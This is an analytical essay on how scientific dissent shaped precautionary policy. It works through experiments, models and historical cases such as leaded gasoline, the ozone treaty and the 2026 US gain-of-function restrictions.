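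A scientist whose work unexpectedly meets the definition must stop the work at once and notify the funder within 24 hours. Scientists who fail to recognise or report such a result, and their institutions, may lose their current federal funding and be ineligible for new life-science funding for up to five years. Funding contracts will also make compliance a condition of payment under the False Claims Act, which allows the government to sue for three times its losses. The board may audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which researchers state that their work is not dangerous.

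Agencies had 90 days to set up the board and 120 days to issue instructions to universities, although another passage allows 180 days for this guidance. Universities have 180 days, until January 2027, to form their review committees and start training staff. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the suspended projects on hold until NIH has its own requirements in place.

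The government has little power over privately funded research for now. Universities that take federal money for the life sciences must report dangerous privately funded projects every year, but the government only strongly encourages institutions with no federal money to follow the rules. The White House concedes that stopping all such work would take a new law.

Lipsitch was less pleased than in 2024. In SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, he says that the ways officials might apply the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, went further, telling *Science* that the aim was to frighten people away from infectious-disease research altogether. She also pointed out that researchers often can't predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they do it. This is a serious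 problem because the rule punishes failure to recognise an unexpected result.

The American Society for Microbiology objected that the categories were so broad that shutting down the research in them would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, wanted the government to fund safer facilities and training instead, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Scientists for Science had taken much the same position in 2014.

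### Did the virologists' resistance lead to the ban?

Opposition from virologists accounts for only part of what happened in the early years, and Covid-19 for only part of what happened later. It is therefore only partly right to say that virologists held off strict rules for about a decade, until the pandemic turned the matter into a partisan fight and politicians imposed a cruder rule than the field could have had earlier.

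Officials knew of the resistance, since Scientists for Science publicised it and the advisory board listened to both sides. The resistance didn't prevent the 2014 pause. It may have limited the 2017 rules, but the board's assessment also favoured a narrow review, and the Cambridge group had never asked for a permanent ban. Neither side could produce convincing numbers. Imperiale and Casadevall, who supported weighing risks against benefits, warned that uncertainty over the figures might only prolong the dispute. They also blamed the government's lack of leadership, which accounts for at least two of the lost years.

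The clearest sign that dissent influenced policy comes from 2023 and 2024, when a broad proposal worried many scientists and the final policy was narrower. This is consistent with the administration relying on their objections, though it may also have narrowed the text to make it workable. The dissent's effect before 2025 is best described as narrowing the policy.

The second half of the explanation is stronger, because the 2025 order came from the White House and the resulting policy differs from what the field's own critics had proposed. The Cambridge group worried about research creating new strains that could cause a pandemic, and tuberculosis and antibody studies are very different from that work. The Biden administration also wrote its policy after the pandemic, and Lipsitch liked most of it, so Covid-19 alone does not explain why the later rule was crude. Between the two policies the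 presidency changed hands, and decisions moved from agencies that work closely with scientists to an administration that distrusted many of them. Fauci answered questions before a Senate committee the day after the ban's release (Zdan, 2026, *Fauci Hearing Brings Renewed Scrutiny to Risky Gain-of-Function Research*).

The President replaced the 2024 policy before anyone could see how well it worked, which suggests that a stricter rule in 2017 would not have prevented the ban. But NIH officials had decided that the Wuhan research did not fall under the 2014 pause or the 2017 review. A broader definition might have put that research before an outside panel, and the agency could then have defended its decision more easily, though we can only guess whether this would have satisfied anyone in 2025.

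It is also hard to judge who was right about the danger. No known outbreak has come from the 2011 bird-flu experiments or their successors. This is weak evidence of safety, because critics feared a rare disaster, and people still disagree about whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory. The benefits are also hard to measure. The defenders were right in 2014 that a formal assessment would struggle with both risks and benefits, and the assessment did not end the dispute.

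### Mirror life

A footnote in the 2026 policy prohibits the creation of mirror organisms by classing it as making an agent more harmful. This prohibition began with scientists who were working towards creating such organisms. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect such a bacterium, and its natural predators might be unable to digest it.

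In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria without strong evidence that they would be safe. The signers included Kate Adamala, a biochemist at the University of Minnesota who had given up trying to develop a mirror cell. Laboratories could already make some mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as drugs, and the signers did not want to restrict those. They thought a complete mirror organism was at least a decade away.

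No government has passed a law against mirror life, and scientists disagree about whether one should. Huxiu reports that some consider a ban premature. They have a point, because nobody has made a mirror organism and the danger is inferred from how ordinary organisms behave. But a ban would disrupt little at this stage, since nobody yet has a career or a company that depends on mirror bacteria. Some of the people best placed to build them were the first to argue against doing so. Fouchier and Kawaoka, by contrast, already had results to publish and laboratories devoted to the work when their critics asked for restraint, and hundreds of colleagues soon took sides.

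## How dissent changes opinions and decisions: experiments and models

Researchers can't rerun the events of 1925 without Robert Kehoe to measure how much his opposition added to that of the companies behind him. But they can show randomly chosen people different amounts of expert disagreement, simulate a scientific community with and without dissenters, or pay students to play a game in which everyone loses money unless enough of them cooperate. These methods separate the effects of dissent from those of money and politics far better than historical cases do, but the participants and simulated agents aren't running governments or companies.

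### Small minorities and public support

In *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) report a survey experiment with 1,000 Americans that varied how much scientists agreed about an environmental problem. Even a small sceptical minority made people doubt that the problem existed and reduced their support for dealing with it, whatever their social and economic background. Support was highest among people who had heard nothing about the scientific debate. Aklin and Urpelainen infer that people assume nearly all scientists agree unless told otherwise. If so, a stronger consensus won't increase support for a policy until hardly any sceptics speak out.

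That inference goes a little beyond the result. People who hear nothing about a debate may be giving no thought to scientists, rather than assuming that scientists agree.

A larger experiment, reported in *“Counting votes” in public responses to scientific disputes*, found a weaker effect. In it, 2,600 Americans read a mock news article about one of eight disputes, on topics that included dietary salt and dark matter. The articles presented 13 splits of scientific opinion, from unanimity on one side to unanimity on the other. The split had some indirect effect on how much agreement readers perceived, but less on their attitudes to the topic or to science. This may be partly because few people have strong feelings about topics like dark matter. Still, the two experiments leave it unclear how much a dissenting minority lowers support for a policy.

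### The gateway belief model

Sander van der Linden and colleagues proposed in 2015 that perceived consensus, the share of experts people think agree, is a gateway to other beliefs. In their model, someone who learns that nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet becomes more convinced of it and more worried about it, and these changes raise support for public action. *The Gateway Belief Model* reports a test of the whole chain on 6,301 Americans, and the results fitted the model.

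The evidence for the later steps is weaker because the experimenters could randomly assign only the message. They had to infer those steps from correlations among people's answers, and someone who already favours climate policy may report more worry for that reason.

*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) describes a broader experiment, with 10,527 people. Before reading anything relevant, they guessed on average that 85 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. Some then read that the figure is 97 percent, while a control group did not. The differences between the two groups afterwards, in standard deviations, were:

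| Outcome | Effect of the message |
|---|---|
| Perceived agreement among scientists | 0.47 |
| Belief that humans cause climate change | 0.10 |
| Belief that the climate is changing | 0.06 |
| Worry | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 |

An effect of 0.47 means that a typical reader of the message gave a higher estimate than about 68 percent of the control group. A typical reader also supported action more than 51 percent of the control group did, but the true effect on support could easily be zero.

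The shrinking numbers are roughly what the gateway model would predict if each step passed on only part of the previous change. But the researchers had not measured all the beliefs beforehand, so they could not test the indirect route. Their samples were also unusually young and educated; two-thirds of participants had a university degree.

A third group also read that 88 percent of climate scientists call climate change a crisis, but this had no further effect on worry or support. Participants had already guessed that figure fairly accurately. The researchers also suggest that 88 percent may be too low to convince people, which would fit Aklin and Urpelainen's finding about small minorities.

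The climate result also holds for other topics. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* combines 43 experiments on climate change, vaccination and genetically modified food, and finds that a single message raises perceived consensus. Earlier meta-analyses, summarised in the 27-country study, found that such messages change people's own beliefs and worry by only about a tenth of a standard deviation.

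All these messages remove doubt rather than add it. If dissent has the opposite effects, it should greatly change what people think experts believe but barely change people's own support for policies. But a single message is a poor model of decades of public argument, and repeated doubt might have a larger effect.

### Party loyalty

Americans' politics also affect how much they think scientists agree about global warming. McCright (2013) found this in a national survey from March 2012, as well as the expected effects of politics on beliefs about warming and support for cutting emissions. Some people may therefore guess what scientists think from their party's position, though a survey alone can't show how many.

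Random assignment avoids the problem, and the experimental results are fairly hopeful. In the 27-country test, people on the right corrected their estimates slightly more than people on the left, apparently because they started further from the true figure. Scientific American's *How to Combat Distrust of Science* describes an earlier experiment in which information about the consensus "neutralized" the effect of people's worldviews.

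Dan Kahan, a legal scholar who studies how group loyalties shape beliefs about risk, doubts that such results carry over to real politics. Outside the laboratory, people meet competing messages and interpret them in ways that fit the groups they belong to. One such message, that politics has corrupted the science, weakens the effect of a consensus statement on supporters of both American parties. Kahan's doubt seems reasonable, because the experiments show that people can take in a fact about experts when nobody is contradicting it, and organised dissenters do contradict it.

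### One expert from each side

Journalists often quote one expert on each side of a claim even when nearly all experts agree, which critics call false balance. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether also reporting how many experts hold each view is enough to correct the problem.

Koehler used real answers from a panel of leading American economists. The panel largely agreed on two statements. For example, 93 percent accepted that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules, and 2 percent disagreed. The panel was split on two others, about robots and the minimum wage. Each of 393 participants saw one statement with the exact percentages. Some also read a comment from one economist on each side, with a label explaining how Koehler had chosen them.

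The paired comments made people see less agreement on the two statements where the economists mostly agreed, even though the percentages were on the same screen. They were also less inclined to think the economists agreed enough to guide government policy. The effects were modest, explaining about 2 or 3 percent of the variation in the answers. People who read the supporting economist first rated the agreement 3.25 out of 5 as a basis for policy, compared with 2.87 for those who read the dissenter first.

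The comments changed very little on the two divided statements. This may be the more relevant result for AI, which none of these experiments covers. AI researchers have no consensus on risk comparable to the 97 percent agreement among climate scientists, so quoting one researcher from each side probably misleads readers less than it does on climate change.

### Selective sharing

Surveys measure how individual readers react, while network models simulate how beliefs spread through a community. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) built a network model to examine the American tobacco industry's campaign of the 1950s. In 1954 an industry committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised research favourable to cigarettes. Much of the campaign relied on genuine research by independent scientists.

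In the model, scientists choose between two options. Option A works half the time, and everyone knows it. Option B is slightly better, say 55 percent, but nobody knows whether it is better or worse than A. Each round goes as follows:

1. Every scientist who thinks B is probably better tests it a fixed number of times.
2. The scientists share their results with the colleagues they are linked to.
3. Everyone updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

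Policymakers also update their beliefs, but they run no tests and hear from only some of the scientists. They start out sceptical of B. A propagandist who wants them to prefer A sees all the results and forwards only those in which B happened to do badly.

This works because a few misleading results can outweigh many ordinary ones. Suppose 20 scientists each test B ten times. By chance, about 26 percent of the studies will find fewer than five successes, so the propagandist can expect about five misleading results every round. An ordinary study multiplies the odds in favour of B by about 1.2 on average, while a typical misleading one divides them by about 1.8. Five misleading results therefore cancel about 16 ordinary ones, and a policymaker who listens to fewer than 16 of the 20 scientists will tend to move towards the wrong answer, even though the scientists themselves can all reach the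 right one.

Larger studies are the best protection against the propagandist. About 13 percent of studies with 100 tests each are misleading, compared with fewer than one in a thousand studies with 1,000 tests. Adding more small studies can make matters worse, because it gives the propagandist more misleading results to forward without helping a policymaker who has time to hear from only a few scientists.

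The propagandist can also fund new research and publish only the favorable results. A propagandist who can afford 1,000 tests does best by running 1,000 studies of one test each and publishing the roughly 450 in which B fails, because a single study of 1,000 tests would almost certainly support B. Even so, Weatherall and colleagues find that forwarding other people's results is often the better strategy, because it costs little and isn't tainted by industry funding.

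They also replaced the propagandist with a fair-minded journalist, who passed on one result for B and one for A each round. Policymakers who relied on this journalist still moved towards the truth, but more slowly than if the journalist had chosen results at random, and they never did better than under random selection.

In the climate dispute, Fred Singer's reliance on satellite temperatures came close to selective sharing. But the policymakers in the model are more gullible than most real ones, because they treat the propagandist's results like anyone else's. In 1925, by contrast, David Edsall dismissed Kehoe's results as technically flawed. Weatherall and colleagues accept that officials could learn to discount a biased source, but two of them found in other work that some seemingly sensible ways of doing this leave a community permanently divided.

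Disagreement among scientists also has a benefit. In earlier work with these models, a community that agreed too quickly could settle on the wrong theory after a chance run of misleading results. A long debate gives scientists time to correct the error. But it also gives a propagandist more results to publicise, which can harm the public.

### Dissenters who resist the evidence

In *Influence and seepage* (2019), Lewandowsky, Pilditch and colleagues modelled dissenters who take part in the scientific discussion themselves. The model partly quantifies co-author Naomi Oreskes's history of the climate dispute.

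They simulated 1,000 scientists who start in 1950 with a belief of only 1 percent that the climate is changing. Every year each scientist adds the latest global temperature to those in memory, typically the past 15 years, and calculates the trend. The scientists then compare trends with one another five times before the next year's data arrive. Each trend changes the odds of climate change by a factor of

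10^(β − S)

where β is the trend in degrees a year and S is a bias against seeing warming. For ordinary scientists S is zero. With warming of 0.02 degrees a year, each update multiplies the odds by about 1.05, and a scientist needs about 100 updates, or 17 years, to get from 1 percent to an even chance. By about 2000 the simulated scientists were virtually certain.

In the model by Lewandowsky and colleagues, the dissenters look only at the last three years, a period short enough for random variation to hide the trend. They stayed sceptical only when they were also given a bias of 0.015 degrees a year, which cancels most of the warming they would otherwise see. The short period alone was not enough, because even three-year trends point upwards more often than not.

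Dissenters had almost no effect on their colleagues when they accounted for 3 percent of the community and 3 percent of its discussions, close to the real share of dissenters among climate scientists. A larger share of either delayed the consensus but never prevented it. Another 1,000 agents represented the public, who see no data and hear only scientists' and dissenters' interpretations of it. They reached the right answer even when 20 percent of the voices were dissenting. They stayed unconvinced only when dissenters got attention far out of proportion to their numbers, up to half of everything the public heard.

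A half share was realistic for a time. Lewandowsky and colleagues cite a study of leading American newspapers which found that more than half of the climate coverage from 1988 to 2002 balanced the two sides. But another study they cite found that only 17 percent of articles from 2011 and 2012 quoted a dissenter. In the model, 17 percent would not be enough to keep the public in doubt, so something else, such as party loyalty, must explain much of the remaining doubt.

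Lewandowsky and colleagues concede that their simulated public lagged far behind real Americans, who had largely accepted climate change 20 years earlier. Their model leaves out politics and differences in the credibility of sources. The formula they chose also determines how fast beliefs change, so the length of any delay in the model means little.

Neither team can say whether a particular dissenter deserves a hearing, because both decided in advance what was true and had the dissenters or the propagandist oppose it. Ephraim Anderson was largely right about *E. coli* in 1975, and advice based on a model that treated him as a source of error would have been wrong.

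Lewandowsky and colleagues also cite an experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues in which a committed minority of about 25 percent overturned a convention the rest of the group had adopted. Simulated climate scientists resisted a similar minority because they kept receiving new temperature data. A voluntary moratorium is partly a convention and partly a judgement about danger. If it stops the experiments that would measure the danger, as happened in 1974, its supporters have less new evidence to keep them in agreement.

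### Games with a threshold

Most precautions also need several parties to act together, and economists study this with games played for real money. In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues gave each member of a six-person group €40. Over ten rounds the players could pay into a common account, and if the group fell short of €120, everyone risked losing whatever they had kept. Half of the groups reached the target when the risk was 90 percent, one in ten did when it was 50 percent, and none did when it was 10 percent.

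Missing the target was sensible when the risk was 10 percent, because a player's fair share of the target was €20 and the expected loss from missing it was only €4. A dissenter who convinced players that the danger was that small would have changed their behaviour, and the players would have been better off if the dissenter was right.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how players behave when they don't know how much restraint is enough. Groups of ten students had to buy at least 150 chips between them or lose €15 each. Each player's first ten chips cost 10 cents apiece and the next ten €1, so an equal share of 15 chips cost €6.

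When the players knew the threshold, the great majority of groups reached it. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, cooperation collapsed and nearly every group suffered the loss.

The reason is that the value of an extra chip depends on whether players know the threshold. If they know it is 150 and the others have bought 135, a player who pays €6 for the last 15 saves €15. This is a coordination game, in which each player wants to contribute as long as the others do. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth €1.50 to the whole group but only 15 cents to the buyer, who pays €1 for an expensive chip. The game is then a prisoners' dilemma, in which each player does better by leaving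 the cost to others.

A narrower range restores the incentive. If the threshold lay within a ten-chip range, each chip would cut the risk by ten percentage points and be worth €1.50 to the person who bought it. Barrett and Dannenberg ran further games in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* and found that behaviour changed sharply around the dividing line that this kind of reasoning predicts, with groups mostly cooperating when the range was narrower and mostly failing to when it was wider.

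Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that "nature herself enforces an agreement" when the threshold is clear and the disaster is bad enough. He doesn't expect this to happen with the climate. He told Climate Central that uncertainty about the threshold would have to be close to zero, and that it never will be. Still, in games that Barrett and Dannenberg (2013) ran, players contributed more to avoid crossing an uncertain threshold than to limit damage that grew gradually, though often not enough.

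These results suggest that a dissenter can harm cooperation more by disputing where the danger begins than by disputing how bad it would be, provided everyone still thinks it worth avoiding. However, the players all heard the same range from the experimenters, not from experts, and believed it. In a real dispute, one government may trust an expert who puts the threshold at 120 while another trusts one who puts it at 180. The ozone negotiators also had no agreed threshold but succeeded, partly because of their treaty's trade rules.

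### Ten parties and one doubter

A simple example shows how far one changed opinion can spread. Suppose ten parties can each hold back from a dangerous activity at a cost of 6, and a disaster would cost each of them 15. The danger disappears only if all ten hold back. Each party has its own estimate, *p*, of the chance of disaster if they don't. If a party trusts the others to hold back, joining them is worthwhile when

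15*p* > 6, or *p* > 6/15 = 40 percent.

At first, all ten parties put the danger at 80 percent. Each expects to lose 12 without an agreement, so it is worth giving up 6 to prevent that. Then a respected expert persuades one party that the danger is only 30 percent. Its expected loss falls to 4.5, less than the 6 it would give up, so it drops out. The other nine still put the danger at 80 percent, but their restraint no longer prevents anything, so they have no reason to continue it and the agreement ends.

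If eight parties are enough, the agreement can still hold with two doubters staying out, but not with three. Each of the eight knows that the agreement would fail if it withdrew, so it still gives up 6 to avoid an expected loss of 12. The two outsiders are protected without contributing, which gives a party that privately believes in the danger a reason to repeat the dissenting expert's arguments.

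Dissent can break the agreement without changing anyone's estimate of the danger. Suppose the agreement works only if all ten parties hold back, and all still put the danger at 80 percent, but each is unsure whether the others have listened to the dissenting expert. Holding back is then worthwhile only if 15 × 0.8 × *q* is more than 6, where *q* is the chance that all nine others hold back, so *q* must be above 50 percent. If the nine decide independently, each must be more than about 93 percent likely to hold back. A well-publicised dispute could easily reduce that likelihood below 93 percent.

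The other parties could pay the doubter who estimates 30 percent to join. That doubter needs only 1.5 more to want to take part, while each of the others gains 6 if the agreement holds. Rich countries made a similar offer in 1990, when they promised money to help poorer ones give up CFCs. But if one doubter is paid, other parties might claim to have doubts so that they are paid too.

### Ministers, regulators and company heads

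Koehler's participants earned 25 cents each, and the players in the threshold games were students with a few euros at stake. A minister, by contrast, hears experts repeatedly, chooses many of them, and can ask one to answer another. A single-message experiment might detect something like the quick effect of Edward Teller's 1957 visit on Eisenhower's public statements, but it would miss Eisenhower's change of policy a year later.

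The survey experiments are more informative about an indirect route, in which dissent changes voters' minds and voters then restrain politicians. But dissent had almost no effect on support for action in these experiments, so there is little reason to think this route is strong. Politicians may still believe it works, as Frank Luntz did when he advised Republicans to stress scientific uncertainty.

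Regulators have to justify their decisions under a particular law. None of these experiments varied the legal standard, although it mattered a great deal in decisions about lead and CFCs.

The games leave out the competition that company heads face. Players who buy chips lose only what they paid for them, but a company that holds back may also lose customers to a rival that doesn't. In the ten-party example, the cost of holding back alone would then be more than 6, and a company would need more confidence that its rivals would follow before it held back first. DuPont had the opposite incentive because it hoped to sell substitutes for CFCs.

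## Why dissent stopped some precautions and not others

The six cases differ in so many ways that any theory about dissent fits at least one of them. The table compares the cases, and its last row shows what happened to each measure. The dissenters did not always cause that outcome.

| | Leaded gasoline | Nuclear test ban | Recombinant DNA | Ozone | Climate change | Gain-of-function research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
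| **Measure proposed** | No sales until shown safe | End to all nuclear tests | Graded safety rules (1975); federal law (1977) | Worldwide cuts in CFCs | Binding limits on emissions | Halt to the riskiest experiments, then strict review |
| **Dissenters and their stake** | Little-known doctor working for the makers | Famous physicists with a weapons laboratory | Nobel laureates, later much of the field, defending their own work | Industry scientists; Lovelock | A few eminent scientists, some with industry money | Virologists, some running the experiments |
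| **Who had to comply** | Three large companies | Three nuclear powers | Biologists; under the bills, companies too | A few large manufacturers | Almost everyone who burns fuel | Federally funded laboratories |
| **Who could overrule them** | States and cities; no federal agency until the 1970s | Three governments and two-thirds of the US Senate | NIH for the rules; Congress for the law | EPA at home; governments by treaty | Two-thirds of the Senate for a treaty; later the EPA | The US government, as funder |
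| **Could officials grade or split it?** | Yes, by lead content | Yes, by place of test | Yes, by level of risk | Yes, by percentage and date | Yes, by percentage and date | Yes, by type of experiment |
| **Substitute** | Alcohol and benzol blends | Underground tests | Weakened bacteria and phages | New chemicals within about five years | Partial, and costly at first | Disputed |
| **Visible event** | Factory deaths, 1924 | Fallout on a fishing boat, 1954 | None | Antarctic ozone hole, 1985 | Nothing as sudden | Laboratory accidents, 2014; Covid-19 |
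| **Outcome** | Delayed by decades | Narrowed | Rules unaffected; law blocked | Stalled 1980–85; treaty went through | Treaty limits blocked in the US, not in Britain or California's own law | Narrowed until 2024; ban in 2026 |

Disasters and discoveries got people's attention but did not settle these disputes. The Bayway deaths interrupted sales of leaded gasoline for about a year, while biologists agreed on the DNA rules although no accident had occurred. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) summarizes case studies of nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Opponents of nuclear power often cite the Fukushima accident, but Korzekwa can't tell whether such events create opposition or just give existing opponents a memorable example.

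When officials could adopt a measure gradually or in part, they often compromised, for example by banning all nuclear tests except those underground. That explains why some precautions were narrowed, but not why others failed, since regulators could have reduced the lead in gasoline in steps at any time. Substitutes also made little difference until someone powerful wanted to sell or use them.

### Prominence and numbers

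Famous dissenters get a hearing, as Teller did when his visit to the White House changed what Eisenhower told reporters two days later. Paul Crutzen, an atmospheric chemist and Nobel laureate, had a more lasting effect on geoengineering, or deliberately cooling the planet. Climate scientists had long treated research on it as taboo. In 2006 Crutzen published a paper on cooling the Earth with reflective particles, and two years later the number of papers on the subject had risen more than twentyfold, according to Korzekwa. The taboo was a shared habit that no funder or regulator backed, so one respected scientist could do a great deal to end it.

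But prominence explains the six outcomes poorly. Watson and Lederberg were both Nobel laureates, yet they lost within a day. Kehoe was barely known in 1925, and became the leading authority on lead largely because the industry gave him a laboratory. The two laureates who signed for Scientists for Science did not prevent a funding pause less than three months later. Laureates took both sides on nuclear testing, so officials could choose whichever they preferred.

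The number of dissenting experts does not consistently explain which precautions were stopped. It fits the DNA disputes, where about five biologists voted against the rules and lost, and hundreds signed letters against the federal bills two years later and won. But the outcomes of the two treaties were the opposite of what we would expect if numbers were decisive. The United States refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol even though the climate dissenters were a tiny minority in their field. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, when most scientists still thought the ozone hole might be natural.

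The number of dissenting experts probably matters when the experts themselves have to obey the rule, because legislators know that a hostile majority can make it unworkable. The biologists were in that position in 1977, but climate scientists never have been, since they produce almost none of the world's emissions.

### The burden of proof

Similar gaps in the evidence led to opposite decisions under different standards of proof. Under Kehoe's rule, leaded gasoline stayed on sale for decades because data were missing. Despite such gaps, regulators later restricted it under the Clean Air Act and banned most CFC sprays under a similar standard.

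Ordinary scientific practice also assigns a burden of proof. In *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, Miller discusses the convention of calling a result significant only if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5 percent of the time. Researchers who follow this convention when testing whether a substance is harmful in effect presume that it is safe. Miller thinks a society may reasonably relax the figure to 7 percent, or presume harm instead. A 45 percent threshold would be useless, because researchers could hardly tell an effect from luck.

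A favourable standard is not enough to secure a precaution, though. The EPA had one for CFCs throughout the early 1980s, and its proposal for wider controls still failed. The United States joined a climate convention whose parties agreed not to use uncertainty as a reason for delay, then cited uncertainty as one of its reasons for rejecting Kyoto. Dissenters can also fight over the burden of proof itself, as Kehoe did with great success in 1925. The burden of proof still explains why dissent stopped some precautions and not others, provided that somebody with power wants to act, because it then determines how much dissenters have to show.

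### Who could overrule the dissenters

The NIH could impose the DNA rules on most American biologists in 1975 whether or not Watson agreed, but the Surgeon General had no such power over the makers of leaded gasoline in 1925. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) draws on nuclear non-proliferation, export controls and the ethics boards that review experiments on people. It concludes that guidelines and voluntary frameworks "consistently fail to constrain motivated actors", and that automatic penalties work better than discretionary ones. The ozone treaty's import bans fit this conclusion well.

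Regulators with binding power also have a reason to keep precautions despite dissent because, as Korzekwa points out, people blame them for approving something that goes wrong but rarely for refusing something that would have gone well. Norms enforced by ethics boards helped keep companies from running challenge trials for the first Covid-19 vaccines. This restraint may have been a mistake, since such trials might have brought the vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives.

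This pattern has exceptions. Biologists everywhere observed the 1974 moratorium even though it bound hardly any of them, partly because they expected a new decision within months. A single authority can also remove a precaution as easily as it imposes one. The EPA repealed its own endangerment finding, and one presidential order replaced the 2024 policy on gain-of-function research before it took effect.

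A better version of this explanation is based on how many parties must agree to a measure. Opponents of the DNA rules had to win over the one agency that funded most of the research. Opponents of a climate treaty needed only 34 of 100 senators, and either superpower could block a complete test ban by refusing the other's terms for inspection. When more parties can block a measure, dissenters have to convince fewer of them. The ozone treaty also needed many governments, but its trade rules made it expensive for any of them to stay out. In this form the explanation fits all six cases, though it accounts better for how easily a precaution can fail than for who makes it fail.

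### Industry and the military

Powerful organisations, as well as some scientists, opposed each precaution that stalled for decades. General Motors and Standard Oil wanted leaded gasoline, the Joint Chiefs wanted to continue nuclear testing, and coal and car companies opposed limits on carbon dioxide. Policy on lead and CFCs also changed when a large company's interests changed. General Motors came to need unleaded fuel for its catalytic converters, and DuPont saw a market for CFC substitutes.

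Korzekwa writes that the technologies in the three AI Impacts studies were worth billions or even trillions of dollars to society, but that it is unclear who could have collected the money. Cleaner air from nuclear power benefits everyone a little, and a drug company might have earned nothing extra from an earlier vaccine. Korzekwa calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. Few people will pay to fight a precautionary rule if nobody in particular loses by following it.

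Industry backing does not explain every case. European CFC manufacturers opposed strong controls but managed only to weaken the treaty. The federal DNA bills failed when the biotechnology industry consisted of a few small companies, and gain-of-function research has never had a large industry behind it.

The effect of scientists' own opposition is clearest in those last two exceptions. When a rich industry wants the same result as the dissenting scientists, it might have won without them. Industry support therefore makes it hardest to tell what dissent contributed, even though it best predicts long delays. The biologists of 1977 and the virologists of 2023 had no such ally. They faced the threat of regulation themselves, and their objections probably changed the outcome.

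So organised interests, the burden of proof and the number of parties that must agree remain possible explanations, while the dissenters' prominence and numbers explain the outcomes only in the limited ways described above.

### What six famous cases can't settle

The six cases can't cover all eight combinations of the three yes-or-no factors, and the factors tend to go together. In 1925, the critics of leaded gasoline had to prove harm, no federal agency could overrule the companies, and the companies were rich. At Asilomar in 1975, Brenner's question put the burden of proof on those who thought the work was safe, one agency could impose the rules, and there was almost no industry. Because these two cases differ on all three factors, comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

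Comparing periods within a single case helps a little. Between 1980 and 1987, the American legal standard for CFCs stayed the same, but DuPont's position and the regulatory outcome both changed. Farman's team also announced the ozone hole in those years, so DuPont's shift may not be the only reason the outcome changed.

The cases are famous partly because of how they ended. Leaded gasoline is a standard example of the dangers of industry science because Kehoe was badly wrong for so long, and Asilomar is a standard example of success because no epidemic followed. Choosing cases by their outcomes can make any feature they happen to share look like a cause.

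Lobbying is even harder to separate from dissent. In *On epistemically detrimental dissent* (2017), Le Bihan and Amadi argue that dissent damages science when skewed research is combined with effective publicity. Publicity usually costs money, so a dissenter without a sponsor may never have reached the officials whose papers historians read. The dissenters who did reach them nearly always had sponsors.

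### Technologies given up without a quarrel

Some technologies were delayed or abandoned without any public fight among experts. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collects examples from several centuries in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). English investors long avoided building mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. Teller, who helped keep underground testing legal, also had plans for a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it.

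Maas finds that restraint seems to have been easier when a single institution controlled the technology, when development took a long time and produced nothing to sell along the way, and when the public disliked the idea. The finding about single-institution control fits the explanation about how many parties must agree, and it draws on a much wider set of examples. But it is still an impression from cases where restraint succeeded. A proper test would also need technologies that had the same features and went ahead anyway.

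The motives behind these decisions are often unclear. Some governments stopped because of cost or infighting, and a few apparently because of the risk. Maas thinks people tend to assume in hindsight that an abandoned technology would never have worked, so they undercount real restraint. In a later essay, *No True Scotland* on the criticalmaas blog, Maas borrows a comparison with the giant wooden towers of the Kushan empire, which burned so completely that historians can only guess what they looked like.

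Few people have examined these cases closely. Maas has described a working list of about 160 candidates, many of which still need analysis. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* applies a stricter test, counting only cases in which concern about harm to other people outweighed a strong incentive to pursue the technology. AI Impacts had investigated three cases by late 2023. Its list of plausible cases still to be studied includes CFCs, which might fail the test because DuPont hoped to earn so much from replacing them.

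Because of these gaps, the six cases could make restraint look harder than it is, if scientists and officials often drop dangerous ideas quietly. They could also make dissent look weaker than it is, if a respected expert can often block a precaution in committee. Nobody has counted how often either happens.

### Whether to discourage harmful dissent

Some philosophers think certain kinds of dissent do enough damage to deserve a label and perhaps a response. In *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, Biddle and Leuschner (2015) accept that dissent usually helps science, but argue that it can also slow science down by forcing researchers to answer the same bad objections repeatedly or by making them afraid to state their conclusions as strongly as they should. In 2005, for example, the American congressman Joe Barton demanded funding records, computer code and a detailed work history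 from the climate scientist Michael Mann, who had to get legal help to reply. Some climate scientists have admitted to softening their claims to avoid attack, though Biddle and Leuschner concede that the size of this effect needs more study.

They do not judge dissenters by motive, partly because money and fame also drive a lot of good research. They argue instead that dissent from a hypothesis harms science if four conditions all hold:

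- wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences;
- the dissenting research breaks established scientific standards;
- it protects producers from a false alarm at the cost of exposing the public to a missed danger;
- the producers and the public are largely different people.

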